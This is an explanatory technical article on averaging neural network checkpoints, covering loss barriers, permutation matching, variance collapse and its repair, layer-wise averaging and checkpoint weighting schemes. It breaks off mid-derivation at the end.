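# Averaging Neural Network Checkpoints: Effects on Weights, Probes and Safety Scores

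## What can be averaged and why the results differ

Checkpoint averaging combines several trained versions of a neural network by taking a mean. Engineers use it to get a better model out of training runs they have already finished. Researchers use it to find out what a training method usually produces, since any single run may have done well by chance. The mean can be taken over the networks' weights, their outputs, the small classifiers ("probes") that researchers fit to their internal states, or their test scores. For the same set of networks, one of these averages can be perfect while another is zero.

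### The parts of a network

A neural network is a function with many adjustable numbers, called parameters. Most of them are weights, which multiply the signals passed from one unit to the next. Each unit adds up its incoming signals, adds a constant called a bias (also a parameter), and passes the sum through a simple non-linear function. A common choice is relu, which leaves positive numbers unchanged and turns negative ones into zero. The units between input and output are called hidden units, and their values for a given input are the network's activations. Activations change with the input, unlike parameters, which stay fixed while the network is in use. A classifier or language model outputs logits, which are raw scores for each possible label or next word, and the softmax function turns them into probabilities.

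Training starts from random parameter values and changes them in small steps to lower the loss, a number that measures how wrong the outputs are. A checkpoint is a copy of all the parameters saved at one point in training. A seed is a number that fixes a run's random choices, such as the starting values and the order of the data. *The MultiBERTs* (Sellam, Yadlowsky and colleagues, 2021) released 25 copies of BERT, an early language model, that differ only in their starting values and data order. It also released 28 checkpoints from partway through training for each of five runs, for a total of 165 checkpoints including the 25 final models.

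In *The Butterfly Effect*, Kwok, Altıntaş and colleagues (2025) trained pairs of copies of a network on the same data in the same order, after slightly changing one copy in each pair. Changing a single weight early in training was enough to make the two copies reach different solutions, but the same change later in training was not.

Most current models are pretrained on a large general dataset to produce a base model, then fine-tuned from its parameters on narrower data. Models fine-tuned from the same base therefore share a starting point, unlike networks trained from scratch with different seeds. Song and Zheng (2026), in *Model Merging in the Era of Large Language Models*, call this shared start the most important single factor in whether language models' weights can be combined. It does not guarantee that they can. Kwok and colleagues found pretrained networks far more stable than randomly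 initialized ones, but the stability varied a lot from task to task, and more pretraining sometimes reduced it.

### The four averages

A network with parameters θ gives output f(x, θ) on input x. The k models that go into the average are called members, and their parameters are θ₁ to θₖ. A bar marks a plain mean, so θ̄ = (θ₁ + … + θₖ)/k.

| Average of | Formula | Cost to run | Question |
|---|---|---|---|
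| Weights | f(x, θ̄) | One network | How does the single model at the mean of the parameters behave? |
| Outputs | [f(x, θ₁) + … + f(x, θₖ)]/k | k networks, on every input | What do the members answer when pooled? |
| Probes | w̄·a + b̄, where a is a vector of activations | Almost nothing beyond the network that supplies a | Does one direction mark the same property in every member? |
| Scores | [S(θ₁) + … + S(θₖ)]/k, where S is a test score | k test runs, once | How well does this training method usually do? |

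All four also exist in weighted versions, in which each member gets its own share and the shares add up to one.

The formulas for averaging weights and averaging outputs differ only in whether the mean is taken inside the function or outside it. *Model soups* (Wortsman, Ilharco and colleagues, 2022) compares the two formulas and the memory and compute needed to run each. (A model soup is a weight average of models that engineers fine-tuned separately from one base model.) Ten separate networks of three billion parameters each must hold thirty billion parameters in memory and run ten passes for every word they produce, while their weight average needs a tenth of both. Adapters, which are small sets of weight changes on top of a frozen base model, save most of the memory because the members share the base, but each member still needs its own pass.

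An output ensemble can average either the logits or the probabilities. Suppose one member gives a label a probability of 0.99 and another gives it 0.40. The mean probability is 0.695. Averaging the logits and then converting to a probability gives about 0.89, because the very confident member's extreme logit has more effect on the average. It isn't settled which method is better. *BUMP* (2026) describes logit averaging as often sharper and more accurate, while Lotfi, Caccia and colleagues (2026), in *Trade-offs in Ensembling, Merging and Routing Among Parameter-Efficient Experts*, found that averaging probabilities consistently did better for their adapters. Their adapters came from different clusters of tasks, so for many inputs some members were probably confident about material outside their training. Averaging probabilities helps in that situation because it limits the confident member's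 influence.

The linear probe in the table multiplies each activation in the vector a by a weight and adds up the results. A high total means that a property is present, for instance that a request concerns a cyberattack. Probes need little extra computation because the network computes its activations anyway. *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (Kramár, Engels and colleagues, 2026) estimates that its probes use less than a ten-thousandth of the computation a language model needs to read the same requests. If all the probes read the same network, averaging their weights gives the same result as averaging their scores. If each probe was trained on a different member's activations, the averaged probe doesn't correspond to any one network, and someone has to choose which activations to feed it.

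Averaging scores does not produce a new model. Sellam and colleagues distinguish an artifact, meaning one particular trained model, from the procedure that produced it (architecture, data, starting values and loss function). A mean score over seeds is an estimate about the procedure, and it may not match the score of any of the individual models.

### Two networks that compute |x|

A very small network is enough to distinguish all four. It has one input, two hidden units and one output, with input weights (1, −1), output weights (1, 1) and no biases. It computes relu(x) + relu(−x), which equals |x|, the absolute value of x. For example, the hidden units are 3 and 0 when x = 3, and 0 and 3 when x = −3, so the output is 3 in both cases.

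Swapping the two hidden units changes the input weights to (−1, 1) and leaves the output weights at (1, 1). For x = 3, the hidden units now hold 0 and 3, and the output is still 3. The swapped network has different parameters but computes the same function.

The average of the two outputs at x = 3 is (3 + 3)/2 = 3, which is correct. The average of the two sets of input weights is (0, 0), so both hidden units receive nothing and the output is relu(0) + relu(0) = 0. It is 0 for every other input too. Stopping short of the midpoint helps only in part: a quarter of the way from one network to the other the output at x = 3 is 1.5, and it climbs back to 3 as the mixture approaches the second network. (The loss barrier between two networks is a measure of how much the loss rises along such a line.)

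Averaging the probes fails in the same way. In the original network, the probe (1, −1) recovers x exactly, including its sign, from the hidden units, because relu(x) − relu(−x) = x. In the swapped copy, the correct probe is (−1, 1). The mean of the two probes is (0, 0), which outputs zero on either network. Averaging the scores does give an accurate result. Both networks compute |x| without error, so their mean error is zero, but that mean doesn't show that the averaged weights are useless.

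Larger networks have many more such copies. A hidden layer with L units has L! equivalent orderings, as *Federated Learning with Matched Averaging* (2020) points out, so ten units allow more than 3.6 million. Nothing makes networks trained from scratch with different seeds end up with the same one. *Parle* (2017) reports a validation error close to 90% for a plain weight average of separately trained copies of a network, and 18.7% once the hidden units were put in matching order. Even after alignment, *REPAIR* (2022) found that the hidden units of averaged networks respond less to the input the deeper they are, until they are nearly constant. This is a milder form of the zeros in the |x| example.

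Averaging can also change the function without a swap. For any positive number a, relu(ax) = a·relu(x), a property that *On the Symmetries of Deep Learning Models and their Internal Representations* (2022) uses to build networks with different weights and the same function. The |x| network still computes |x| if its input weights are doubled to (2, −2) and its output weights are halved to (½, ½). The average of this network and the original has input weights (1.5, −1.5) and output weights (0.75, 0.75), so it computes 1.125·|x|. At x = 3 it gives 3.375, while both networks that were averaged give 3.

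### Why the order of operations matters

Averaging parameters generally gives a different result from averaging outputs because a network is not linear in its parameters. *Neural networks with late-phase weights* (2020) notes that the two averages are equivalent for linear models. For example, with y = θx, averaging θ = 2 and θ = 4 gives θ = 3, and 3x is also the mean of 2x and 4x. A network with a hidden layer is not linear in its parameters because it multiplies the parameters of one layer by those of the next and applies ReLU to the sums.

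For a smooth network one can estimate the size of the gap. Put two members at θ̄ + δ and θ̄ − δ. Then

½[f(x, θ̄ + δ) + f(x, θ̄ − δ)] − f(x, θ̄) ≈ ½ δᵀHδ,

where H is the matrix of second derivatives of the output with respect to the parameters. The gap grows with the square of the distance between the members, and it vanishes where the output has no curvature along the line that joins them. That is why two late checkpoints of one run usually average well and two strangers usually don't.

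*Deep Learning Through A Telescoping Lens* (2024) gives such a condition for networks that share part of their training. Once the gradients of the output with respect to the parameters stop changing, averaging the networks' weights gives nearly the same result as averaging their outputs. In its test on a small image classifier, the loss barrier disappeared at about the time the gradients settled. Some gradients kept changing, though, so the condition explains only part of the effect.

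For adapters, "average the weights" is ambiguous unless one specifies which numbers to average, and this is easy to overlook. LoRA, the common kind of adapter, changes a weight matrix by adding the product of two much smaller matrices, A and B. Lotfi and colleagues define merging as averaging the A's and the B's separately. If the matrices were single numbers, one adapter could have A = 3 and B = 1 and another A = 1 and B = 3. Each adds 3 to the weight. The merged adapter has A = 2 and B = 2, so it adds 4, whereas averaging the products would give 3.

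Wortsman and colleagues found that soups of well-chosen models could come close to ensembles in accuracy. But when they combined 20 models that differed only in their seed, the ensemble improved calibration (the match between a model's confidence and how often it is right) and the soup did not have the same effect. The mean of the members' accuracies can't predict the soup's accuracy either, and it can be too high or too low. It is far too high for the |x| pair. With fine-tuned image classifiers, Wortsman and colleagues often found that the soup was more accurate than this mean.

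### Consistent and representative

The mean θ̄ is the point with the smallest total squared distance to the members' parameters, and *On Defining Neural Averaging* (Lee and Ngo, 2025) shows that gradient descent on that kind of distance can reach it. This calculation does not depend on how the members behave, so being the mean is not enough to make a model a good average. The paper proposes that an average should retain what each member learned, and so perform better on each member's training data than on data no member has seen. This is a sensible test of inheritance, but it leaves open whether the model is sound and whether it resembles its members, which are worth testing separately.

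An averaged model is *consistent* if it does its task about as well as a normally trained model and its answers fit together. It is *representative* if its behaviour on each example resembles that of its members. Testing consistency requires running the averaged model itself. Testing representativeness also requires running the members, comparing their answers with the averaged model's on each input, and judging that agreement against how often the members agree with each other. Equal accuracy does not establish representativeness, because two models can each be right 80% of the time but make mistakes on different inputs.

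The averaged |x| network fails both tests, but a model can also pass only the first. An example is a filter built from the two adapters that blocks a request when A·B·x is above 6, where x measures how dangerous the request is. Both members compute 3x, so they block every request with x above 2. The averaged filter computes 4x, so it blocks every request with x above 1.5. If half of the requests between 1.5 and 2 are harmful, the averaged filter is exactly as accurate as its members. It still fails the second test because it blocks every request in that range, while both members allow them.

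The opposite case does not require curvature. For example, a model might answer two questions, whether a bridge is open and whether it is closed, where each logit is simply a bias and a positive logit means yes. One member has logits of 3 and −1 (open), and the other has −1 and 3 (closed). The averaged model has logits of 1 and 1, so it answers yes to both questions. If the members and the average all agree on 98 other questions, the averaged model matches each member on 99 questions out of 100. This makes it highly representative, but its two answers about the bridge still contradict each other. A logit ensemble of the two members gives the same pair of answers, because these logits are linear in the parameters.

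## Testing whether two checkpoints can be averaged

An averaged model can't be consistent unless its loss is low, so loss is the first thing to measure. The usual test compares the losses of several mixtures of two checkpoints with the losses of the originals. It takes a few evaluation runs and no training. Two quick checks come before this test.

### The procedure

The checkpoints need the same architecture, so that each parameter in one has a counterpart of the same shape and role in the other. Language models also need the same tokenizer, the component that cuts text into numbered pieces called tokens. The model stores a vector of weights for each token number. If number 500 stands for "bridge" in one model and "river" in the other, averaging mixes the vectors of two unrelated words. The software won't report an error if the two vocabularies have the same size.

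The other check is whether both checkpoints come from one training run or from separate fine-tuning of one base model. This information is usually in the training records or the model's documentation. A shared training recipe isn't enough. The 25 final MultiBERTs models, for example, share a recipe but have no common ancestor. Checkpoints without a common ancestor can still go through the rest of the test, but they will probably fail it unless someone first matches up their hidden units.

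The mixtures lie on the straight line between the two sets of parameters:

θ(α) = (1 − α)θ₁ + αθ₂, with α between 0 and 1.

The mixture is the first checkpoint at α = 0, the second at α = 1, and their plain mean at α = ½. Every mixture is a complete network, and all of them have to run on the same data. Kwok and colleagues used 11 equally spaced values of α. Some image classifiers have batch normalization layers, which rescale activations using averages stored during training. These averages don't fit a mixture, so one has to recompute them on some training data before measuring the loss.

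The loss barrier is the largest gap between the measured loss and the straight line that joins the losses of the two ends:

B(θ₁, θ₂) = max over α of { L(θ(α)) − [(1 − α)L(θ₁) + αL(θ₂)] }.

Suppose the two checkpoints have losses of 0.20 and 0.24, and the loss at the midpoint is 0.90. The straight-line value there is 0.22, so the gap is 0.68. Measuring two more points might give the following:

| α | Measured loss | Straight-line value | Gap |
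|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.20 | 0.20 | 0 |
| 0.25 | 0.62 | 0.21 | 0.41 |
| 0.5 | 0.90 | 0.22 | 0.68 |
| 0.75 | 1.04 | 0.23 | 0.81 |
| 1 | 0.24 | 0.24 | 0 |

The barrier is therefore at least 0.81. It is the largest gap along the line, so the midpoint gap can understate it but never overstate it. The measurements could also miss a narrow peak between two points. Adilova, Andriushchenko and colleagues (2023) note in *Layer-wise Linear Mode Connectivity* that the loss seems to change smoothly along such lines, although there is no formal proof.

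Some researchers, including Adilova and colleagues, measure only the midpoint, as does *Investigating how ReLU-networks encode symmetries* (2023). That is reasonable if only the plain mean will be used, but it doesn't justify a 75:25 mixture or show that the two checkpoints lie in one region of low loss.

Definitions of the barrier also differ in what they subtract. Frankle, Dziugaite and colleagues (2019), in *Linear Mode Connectivity and the Lottery Ticket Hypothesis*, subtract the mean of the two end losses at every point. The two definitions give the same result when the ends have equal loss. If the loss instead rises steadily from 0.20 at one end to 0.80 at the other, the formula above gives zero, while subtracting the mean of 0.50 from the highest loss gives 0.30. Either version should be reported with the losses themselves, because two poor models can have no barrier between them and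 an equally poor average. The barrier also doesn't show when a mixture has lower loss than both ends, because the gap at the ends is zero and the maximum can't fall below that.

One also has to decide how close to zero the barrier must be. Frankle and colleagues measured classification error at 30 points on the line and accepted an increase of less than 2%. Loss can change while error stays the same, because multiplying all of a classifier's logits by the same positive number changes its confidence but not its predicted labels. *Do We Really Need Permutations?* (Ito, Yamada and colleagues, 2025) therefore rescales the logits before computing a loss barrier, choosing the scale on 20% of the test set and measuring the loss on the rest. Without this step, a mixture can appear to have failed when it is only underconfident.

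Two models with a barrier close to zero have linear mode connectivity, where "mode" means a low-loss solution. Earlier research found curved paths of low loss between separately trained image classifiers. Those paths don't help with averaging, because the mean of two models' weights lies on the straight line between them.

### Why ancestry matters

If two checkpoints lie in a region where the loss is convex, or bowl-shaped, the loss between them never rises above the straight line joining their own losses, so the barrier is zero by definition. Ancestry matters because it affects whether two runs end up in the same bowl.

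Frankle and colleagues tested this by training an image classifier for k steps, copying it, and training both copies to the end with different data orders and random alterations of the images. They measured how much the error rose along the path between the two finished networks. For each value of k, they averaged nine results, from three sets of starting values and three data orders.

With k = 0, the copies share their random starting values but no training. Only the smallest network passed, a classifier of handwritten digits called LeNet, whose error rose by less than a percentage point. For all the others, error on the line rose to the level of random guessing. The larger networks became stable only after some shared training:

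| Network | Images | Split after which the copies stay connected | Share of training |
|---|---|---|---|
| VGG-16 | CIFAR-10 (small photos, 10 classes) | Step 1,000 | 1.5% |
| ResNet-20 | CIFAR-10 | Step 2,000 | 3% |
| Inception-v3 | ImageNet (larger photos, 1,000 classes) | Epoch 28 | 16% |
| ResNet-50 | ImageNet | Epoch 18 | 20% |

These figures are for test images. On the training images, ResNet-50 became stable later, and Inception-v3 did not become stable at any split tested.

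A late split also leaves the copies less time to drift apart, which could have produced the same pattern. To rule this out, the researchers trained the copies of ResNet-20 and VGG-16 for the full number of steps after each split and restarted the learning-rate schedule, which sets the size of the training steps. The barriers were indistinguishable from the earlier ones, so the pattern depended on the state of the network at the split.

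Kwok and colleagues compared copies of a network that differed only in one disturbance to the weights, and measured how large the disturbance had to be at each stage of training to cause a barrier. In a ResNet-20, a disturbance on the scale of 0.01% at the very start was enough to cause a large barrier. The same disturbance had much less effect when applied 0.5% of the way through training. Halfway through, only a very large disturbance, about a tenth of the scale of the network's random starting values, caused any barrier. A wider and shallower network was less sensitive to disturbances, and so was one whose learning rate rose more slowly at the beginning. Combining the two changes helped further but didn't remove the barrier.

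The results for language models are less consistent. Kwok and colleagues fine-tuned MultiBERTs checkpoints from 20,000, 200,000 and 2 million steps of pretraining on five tasks. On two of the tasks, the checkpoint with the most pretraining gave the largest barriers. They saw a similar effect when they fine-tuned the billion-parameter model OLMo on school mathematics problems, starting from checkpoints that had seen between 4 billion and 3 trillion tokens. They suspect that long pretraining can make a model brittle, but they leave the cause open, and each fine-tuning result is an average over only two runs. The finding is still a good reason to test the fine-tuned models themselves rather than assume they can be averaged because they share a base.

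Measuring the distance between the weights cannot replace the test. Pairs that were further apart had higher barriers in the small image classifiers, but distance and barrier had little or no correlation in the fine-tuned language models.

The simplest case is a model and its own parent. Marincione, Crisostomi and colleagues (2025), in *Model Merging Improves Zero-Shot Generalization in Bioacoustic Foundation Models*, mixed Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, a general language model, with NatureLM-audio, a version of it fine-tuned to identify animal sounds. If NatureLM-audio's LoRA adapter adds AB to a weight matrix W, the mixture is

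(1 − α)W + α(W + AB) = W + αAB,

so one can move along the line just by scaling the adapter up or down. The ambiguity about whether to average A and B separately doesn't arise here. Intermediate mixtures worked well on several tasks, and the researchers take this as a sign of linear mode connectivity, although they report accuracies and not a barrier.

### Matching the hidden units of unrelated networks

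Separately trained networks may hold similar hidden units in different orders, like the two |x| networks that averaged to zero. In *The Role of Permutation Invariance in Linear Mode Connectivity of Neural Networks*, Entezari, Sedghi and colleagues (2022) conjectured that these differences in order are the main obstacle to averaging. They proposed that most solutions found by ordinary training belong to one set, and that reordering the units within each network can remove the barriers between all networks in the set. A later, more formal version restricts the conjecture to sufficiently wide networks, meaning those with many units per layer.

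Experiments can support the conjecture but in practice can't refute it, because a failed search for a good ordering doesn't prove that there isn't one. Entezari and colleagues tried extensively to refute it and could not. Ainsworth, Hayase and Srinivasa (2022) calculate in *Git Re-Basin* that a network with three layers of 512 units has about 10³⁴⁹⁸ orderings. They consider the conjecture essentially impossible to disprove for any network of realistic width.

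*Understanding Mode Connectivity via Parameter Space Symmetry* (2025) offers some theoretical support. It examines networks without non-linear functions, whose perfect solutions can fall into separate pieces. Reordering the hidden units moves a solution from one piece to another, so all the solutions become connected. The path between two solutions may be curved, though, so this does not show that they can be averaged.

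Ainsworth and colleagues wrote algorithms that look for a good ordering. Their fastest one, weight matching, leaves network A as it is and reorders network B:

1. Start with B's hidden units in their existing order.
2. Pick a hidden layer. For every possible pair of a unit in A and a unit in B, multiply their corresponding incoming weights, do the same with their outgoing weights, and add everything up. A high total suggests that the two units do similar work.
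3. Find the one-to-one pairing of units with the highest combined total. This is a linear assignment problem, which standard algorithms solve exactly and quickly.
4. Put B's units in that order, moving their biases and their incoming and outgoing weights along with them. B still computes the same function.
5. Go on to the other hidden layers in random order and then start again, because reordering one layer changes the comparison for its neighbours. Stop when nothing changes any more.
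6. Average A with the reordered B.

The procedure needs one step on the |x| networks. A has input weights (1, −1), B has (−1, 1), and both have output weights (1, 1). The score for pairing A's first unit with B's first unit is 1·(−1) + 1·1 = 0, and the score for pairing it with B's second unit is 1·1 + 1·1 = 2. A's second unit scores 2 with B's first unit and 0 with B's second, so swapping B's units gives a total of 4, compared with 0 for the original order. After the swap the two networks are identical, so their average also computes |x|.

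In deeper networks, finding the best order of units for all layers at once is NP-hard, so no known method solves it efficiently in general. Weight matching instead finds an order that can't be improved by changing any single layer. It takes seconds to a few minutes and uses no data. A second algorithm pairs units whose activations are most alike on training examples. A third trains the order directly to lower the loss at the midpoint. It gave better results than the other two by a fairly small margin, but required by far the most computation.

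All three algorithms removed the barrier for classifiers of handwritten digits. On CIFAR-10, Ainsworth and colleagues produced the first barrier-free line between two independently trained ResNets, but only when the networks were very wide. Ito and colleagues reported that ResNet-20 needed 32 times its standard width and VGG-16 needed 4 times. On ImageNet, matching lowered the barrier by 67%. Matching also failed on networks of ordinary width and on networks early in training.

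Ainsworth and colleagues also constructed a pair of solutions that no reordering can connect. This doesn't contradict the conjecture, which covers only solutions that ordinary training finds, but it does show that connectivity depends on how training selects a solution, not just on the architecture.

Matching can't undo every harmless difference between two networks. For example, it can't correct the |x| network with doubled input weights and halved output weights, because the units there are already in the best order. Matching also doesn't help if the two networks have learned different things. Kwok and colleagues tried it on their disturbed copies, and the barriers did not fall. They think the copies had learned different functions, although a better matching algorithm might still find an order that lowers the barriers.

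### Variance collapse and its repair

By 2022 two results on CIFAR-10 seemed to contradict each other. Singh and Jaggi used a strong alignment method on ResNet18 and still found an error barrier of 16%, while Ainsworth and colleagues reported almost no barrier for wide ResNets, even with a simple method. *REPAIR* attributes the difference to the networks' normalization layers and to the way activations fade with depth in an averaged network.

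A short calculation explains the fading. Take a unit in the first hidden layer, and let X₁ and X₂ be its inputs in the two matched networks, before the non-linear function. The averaged network's unit receives (X₁ + X₂)/2. If X₁ and X₂ have the same variance σ² and a correlation of ρ, then

Var[(X₁ + X₂)/2] = σ²(1 + ρ)/2.

If the units match perfectly, their correlation ρ is 1 and averaging leaves the variance unchanged. In practice, ρ is about 0.4 for matched units, so the average keeps only 70% of the variance. In the unmatched |x| networks, the first unit receives x in one network and −x in the other, so ρ is −1 and the average has zero variance.

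The formula is exact only for the first layer, but the losses of variance seem to compound from layer to layer. If each of ten layers kept 70% of the variance it received, less than 3% of the original would remain after the last. In an averaged 35-layer network for handwritten digits, the measured variance fell to nearly zero by the final layer.

The repair rescales and shifts each unit in the averaged network. Both original networks are run on training data to measure the mean and standard deviation of each unit's input, and the averaged network is adjusted to match the average of the two networks' values. At a correlation of 0.4, the scaling factor for a first-layer unit is about 1.2. For deeper layers, the most accurate version runs the averaged network itself on about 5,000 training examples. The corrections can then be folded into the weights, so the final model keeps its original architecture.

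For ResNet18 on CIFAR-10, the repair raised the matched midpoint's accuracy from 66.0% to 94.1%, compared with 95.5% for the two original networks. For ResNet50 on ImageNet, it raised the midpoint's accuracy from below 1% to 56.5%, still about 20 percentage points below the originals. Doubling the network's width reduced that gap to 12.9 points. *REPAIR* suggests that harder data may require wider networks. Its CIFAR-10 networks reached a barrier of nearly zero with 1,024 channels in the last block, while the double-width ImageNet network still had a clear barrier with 2,048.

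Normalization explains the earlier contradiction. Ainsworth and colleagues had used layer normalization, which recalculates the scale for every input and can partly restore lost variance. Batch normalization applies fixed numbers after training, so a loss of variance passes through to the next layer. With ResNet-20 at eight times the standard width, the matched midpoint had an accuracy of 32.3% with batch normalization and 90.3% with layer normalization. The repair raised these figures to 94.4% and 93.2%.

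The repaired network is no longer a plain average. *REPAIR* acknowledges that its results therefore support the conjecture of Entezari and colleagues only if one allows a correction that isn't part of the conjecture.

### The present standing of matching

Later work has made the early successes look narrower. *Random initialisations performing above chance and how to find them* (2022) reports a notable barrier between convolutional networks (the usual kind for images) even after matching. With large learning rates, its evidence suggests, training reaches solutions that really do differ. Ito and colleagues ran weight matching again in 2025. At the midpoint, accuracy fell by about 5 percentage points for a ResNet-20 of 32 times the standard width and by 7 points for a VGG-11 of 16 times the standard width, both on CIFAR-10. The results varied a lot between the three merges they averaged. (They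 also found that networks this wide can average well without any matching.)

In *Analyzing the Role of Permutation Invariance in Linear Mode Connectivity*, Zhan, Li and Wu analysed two-layer networks and found that as width grows, the barrier that remains after matching falls, rises and then falls again, a pattern called double descent. Someone who tests only two widths could easily draw the wrong conclusion about how width affects the barrier.

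Matching more than two networks is harder. If B and C are each matched to A, they are not guaranteed to match each other. *Simultaneous linear connectivity of neural networks modulo permutation* (2024) argues that the existing evidence supports only the claim that each pair of networks has its own suitable ordering. The conjecture is stronger, because it requires a single ordering of each network that works with all the others. The paper offers some first evidence for this stronger claim, since barriers among three networks shrank as width increased.

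Ainsworth and colleagues extended their method to many models by repeatedly matching each one to the mean of the rest. *Robustness and Regularization in Hierarchical Re-Basin* (2025) objects that the mean of unmatched networks is a poor target because it may have a high loss. It proposes merging the models in pairs, then merging the results in pairs, and so on. This takes more computation.

All the experiments in *Git Re-Basin* and *REPAIR* used image classifiers. Ainsworth and colleagues say their program can also handle attention, which transformers, the architecture of most language models, use to combine information from different tokens. But transformers raise two difficulties that are absent from the simple examples. First, all the blocks in a transformer add their results to one running vector, the residual stream, so the same ordering of that vector has to suit every block. *REPAIR*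 describes the same restriction for ResNets. Second, an attention head multiplies two sets of values, queries and keys, so doubling the query weights and halving the key weights leaves the products unchanged. Averaging the altered head with the original then fails in the same way as with the rescaled |x| network, and reordering units can't correct that.

Ito and colleagues wrote in October 2025 that averaging works well for models fine-tuned from a shared base, but that merging independently trained models "remains challenging". An engineer with two language models from different pretraining runs should expect a plain average to fail and treat matching as an experiment.

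### Averaging a single layer

Two whole networks can have a barrier between them without every layer contributing to it. Adilova and colleagues replaced a single layer of one network with the mean of that layer and its counterpart in a second network, then measured the loss. For ResNet18 on CIFAR-10, they found no barrier for any single layer, although averaging the entire networks produced one. This held even when the two networks had different data orders, starting values or training data.

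They then averaged progressively more layers, starting from either the input or the output. The barrier appeared when they included the middle layers. Averaging only the first or only the last layers did not cause it.

Language models mostly behaved similarly, with some exceptions. In a small 12-layer GPT-style model, a few early layers had barriers when the networks started from different weights or were trained with small learning rates. When the first and last layers shared their weights, averaging only the last layer did as much damage as averaging all the layers. The researchers also compared pairs of Pythia models, public language models with the same architecture but different training data. The smaller pairs had a considerable barrier at the last layer, but the larger pair did not.

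Adilova and colleagues offer a partial explanation from linear networks. If only one layer changes, the output changes in proportion, so the squared loss along that line is convex and can't form a hump. But averaging one layer can still raise the loss more than averaging both. Suppose a network computes w₁w₂x, the correct answer is x, and the loss is (1 − w₁w₂)². The weights (w₁, w₂) = (½, 2) and (2, ½) both give zero loss. Averaging both layers gives (1.25, 1.25) and a loss of 0.32. Averaging only the second layer of the first network gives (½, 1.25) and a loss of 0.14, while averaging only its first layer gives (1.25, 2) and a loss of 2.25.

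Convexity doesn't prevent this, because the line ends at the first network with one layer transplanted from the second, rather than at the second network. Here that endpoint is (2, 2), which has a loss of 9. The proof therefore guarantees a low loss only if the network with the transplanted layer also has a low loss. The good results for deep networks are mainly empirical and depend on which network receives the averaged layer. In pairs of vision transformers, the averaged layer often hurt one network much more than the other. It did less damage to networks in flatter regions, where small changes to the weights matter less.

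Adilova and colleagues found that knowing where the barrier arises did not help them choose which layers to average. They were studying federated learning, where several parties train copies of a model on their own data and combine them. They compared averaging only the layers that built up the barrier with averaging only the other layers, and made the same comparison with the most sensitive layers. The results hardly differed.

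### What a low barrier leaves open

The barrier is calculated from average loss on one dataset, so it can hide a large change on a few examples. Suppose the averaged model behaves like both checkpoints on 99% of the examples, but its loss is 2.00 higher on the remaining 1%. The average loss rises by only 0.02, which is easy to dismiss as noise. If those examples are the only dangerous requests in the test set, the averaged model could answer requests that both checkpoints refuse. Ainsworth and colleagues similarly worry that merging may make a model forget rare examples, and they recommend thoroughly auditing any merged model before deployment.

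Connected networks can also differ from each other. Kwok and colleagues found measurably different internal activations in pairs with no barrier, probably because such networks can perform differently on individual examples. A low barrier therefore doesn't show that the average is representative of its members, or even that its members agree.

Whether averaging helps can depend on the prompt. NatureLM-audio had an accuracy of 60 to 80% when Marincione and colleagues asked for either the common or the scientific name of an animal, but only 6 to 12% when they asked for both at once. Mixing in about 30% of the original Llama model raised accuracy on the double question from 6% to 45% for recordings of marine mammals and from 12% to 63% for birds, but lowered accuracy on the single names.

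## Choosing which checkpoints to average and in what proportions

Two checkpoints that pass the barrier test can be averaged, but a long training run produces many more. *Instability in Downstream Task Performance During LLM Pretraining* (Nishida, Isonuma and Oda, 2025) used 523 checkpoints of a single 13-billion-parameter language model. The right choice of checkpoints and proportions depends on why the checkpoints differ. Training on data in random order pushes the weights back and forth, and averaging can cancel that noise. However, averaging also undoes part of the progress made during training.

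### Noise and progress in one run

Suppose a network has a single parameter θ and the loss θ²/2, which is lowest at θ = 0. Training jumps from one side of this minimum to the other, giving checkpoints at +1 and −1. Each has a loss of 0.5, but their mean is 0, which has a loss of 0.

Now suppose the loss is still falling when the run saves a checkpoint at 3 and then one at 1, with losses of 4.5 and 0.5. The mean checkpoint is at 2 and has a loss of 2, four times that of the last checkpoint. Changing the proportions doesn't help, because every mixture of 3 and 1 is further from 0 than the last checkpoint.

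Real checkpoints usually show some of both. If they scatter around a centre m with variance v, one picked at random has an expected loss of m²/2 + v/2. Huang, Tian and colleagues (2026) split the loss the same way in *Trajectory Soup* for networks with many parameters, assuming that it is bowl-shaped in the region the checkpoints cover. Averaging reduces the variance term but does not change m²/2. Adding older checkpoints to the average reduces the variance further, but also moves the centre towards older and worse positions.

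The size of the reduction depends on how independent the checkpoints are. If the deviations of K checkpoints each have variance v and a correlation of ρ with each other, their mean has variance v[1 + (K − 1)ρ]/K. Averaging ten independent checkpoints cuts the variance to a tenth. With ρ = 0.5, averaging ten only cuts it to 55%, while averaging two independent ones cuts it to 50%. Checkpoints saved a few steps apart have strongly correlated deviations because the weights have hardly changed between them. Huang and colleagues cite earlier experiments in which language models gained more from averaging when the learning rate was high and the checkpoints were far enough apart.

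It is more useful to compare the averaged checkpoint with the last or best checkpoint than with the mean loss of the checkpoints that went into it. On a bowl-shaped loss, the averaged checkpoint can never do worse than that mean. For example, the checkpoints at 3 and 1 have a mean loss of 2.5, while their average has a loss of 2.

### Weighting schemes and learning-rate decay

A uniform average gives each of K checkpoints a share of 1/K. An exponential moving average instead keeps one running copy of the weights and updates it whenever a new checkpoint θ arrives:

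θ̄ ← βθ̄ + (1 − β)θ, with β between 0 and 1.

Adding a new checkpoint multiplies each older checkpoint's share of the average by β. This needs only one extra copy of the model, but the engineer has to choose β before seeing the results.

Favouring recent checkpoints is a compromise between the two cases above. If the newer checkpoint gets twice the share of the older one, the average of 3 and 1 moves from 2 to 1.67, and its loss falls from 2 to 1.39. The average of +1 and −1 moves from 0 to −0.33, and its loss rises from 0 to 0.06.

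Averaging has much the same effect as lowering the learning rate. Training runs usually end with smaller and smaller steps so that the weights settle. Stochastic weight averaging, a method from 2018, instead kept the learning rate constant or cycled it, and averaged the weights from different points in the run. Song and Zheng credit it with finding flatter solutions that work better on new data.

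Developers of language models now use averaging in a similar way during pretraining. Huang and colleagues describe two recent versions. Work on pre-trained model averaging, from 2025, relates averages taken while the learning rate is constant to the effect of lowering it. Warmup-stable-merge (WSM) raises the learning rate at the start, holds it constant, and then merges checkpoints instead of lowering the rate. Merging is attractive because it is more flexible than a decay schedule fixed in advance, which makes it harder to add new data or extend a run, as Wang, Kong and colleagues (2026) point out in *QAM*.

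WSM relies on an exact identity. For checkpoints θ₀ to θₖ with shares c₀ to cₖ, let dⱼ = θⱼ₊₁ − θⱼ be the change from one checkpoint to the next. Then

c₀θ₀ + … + cₖθₖ = θ₀ + W₀d₀ + … + Wₖ₋₁dₖ₋₁, where Wⱼ = cⱼ₊₁ + … + cₖ.

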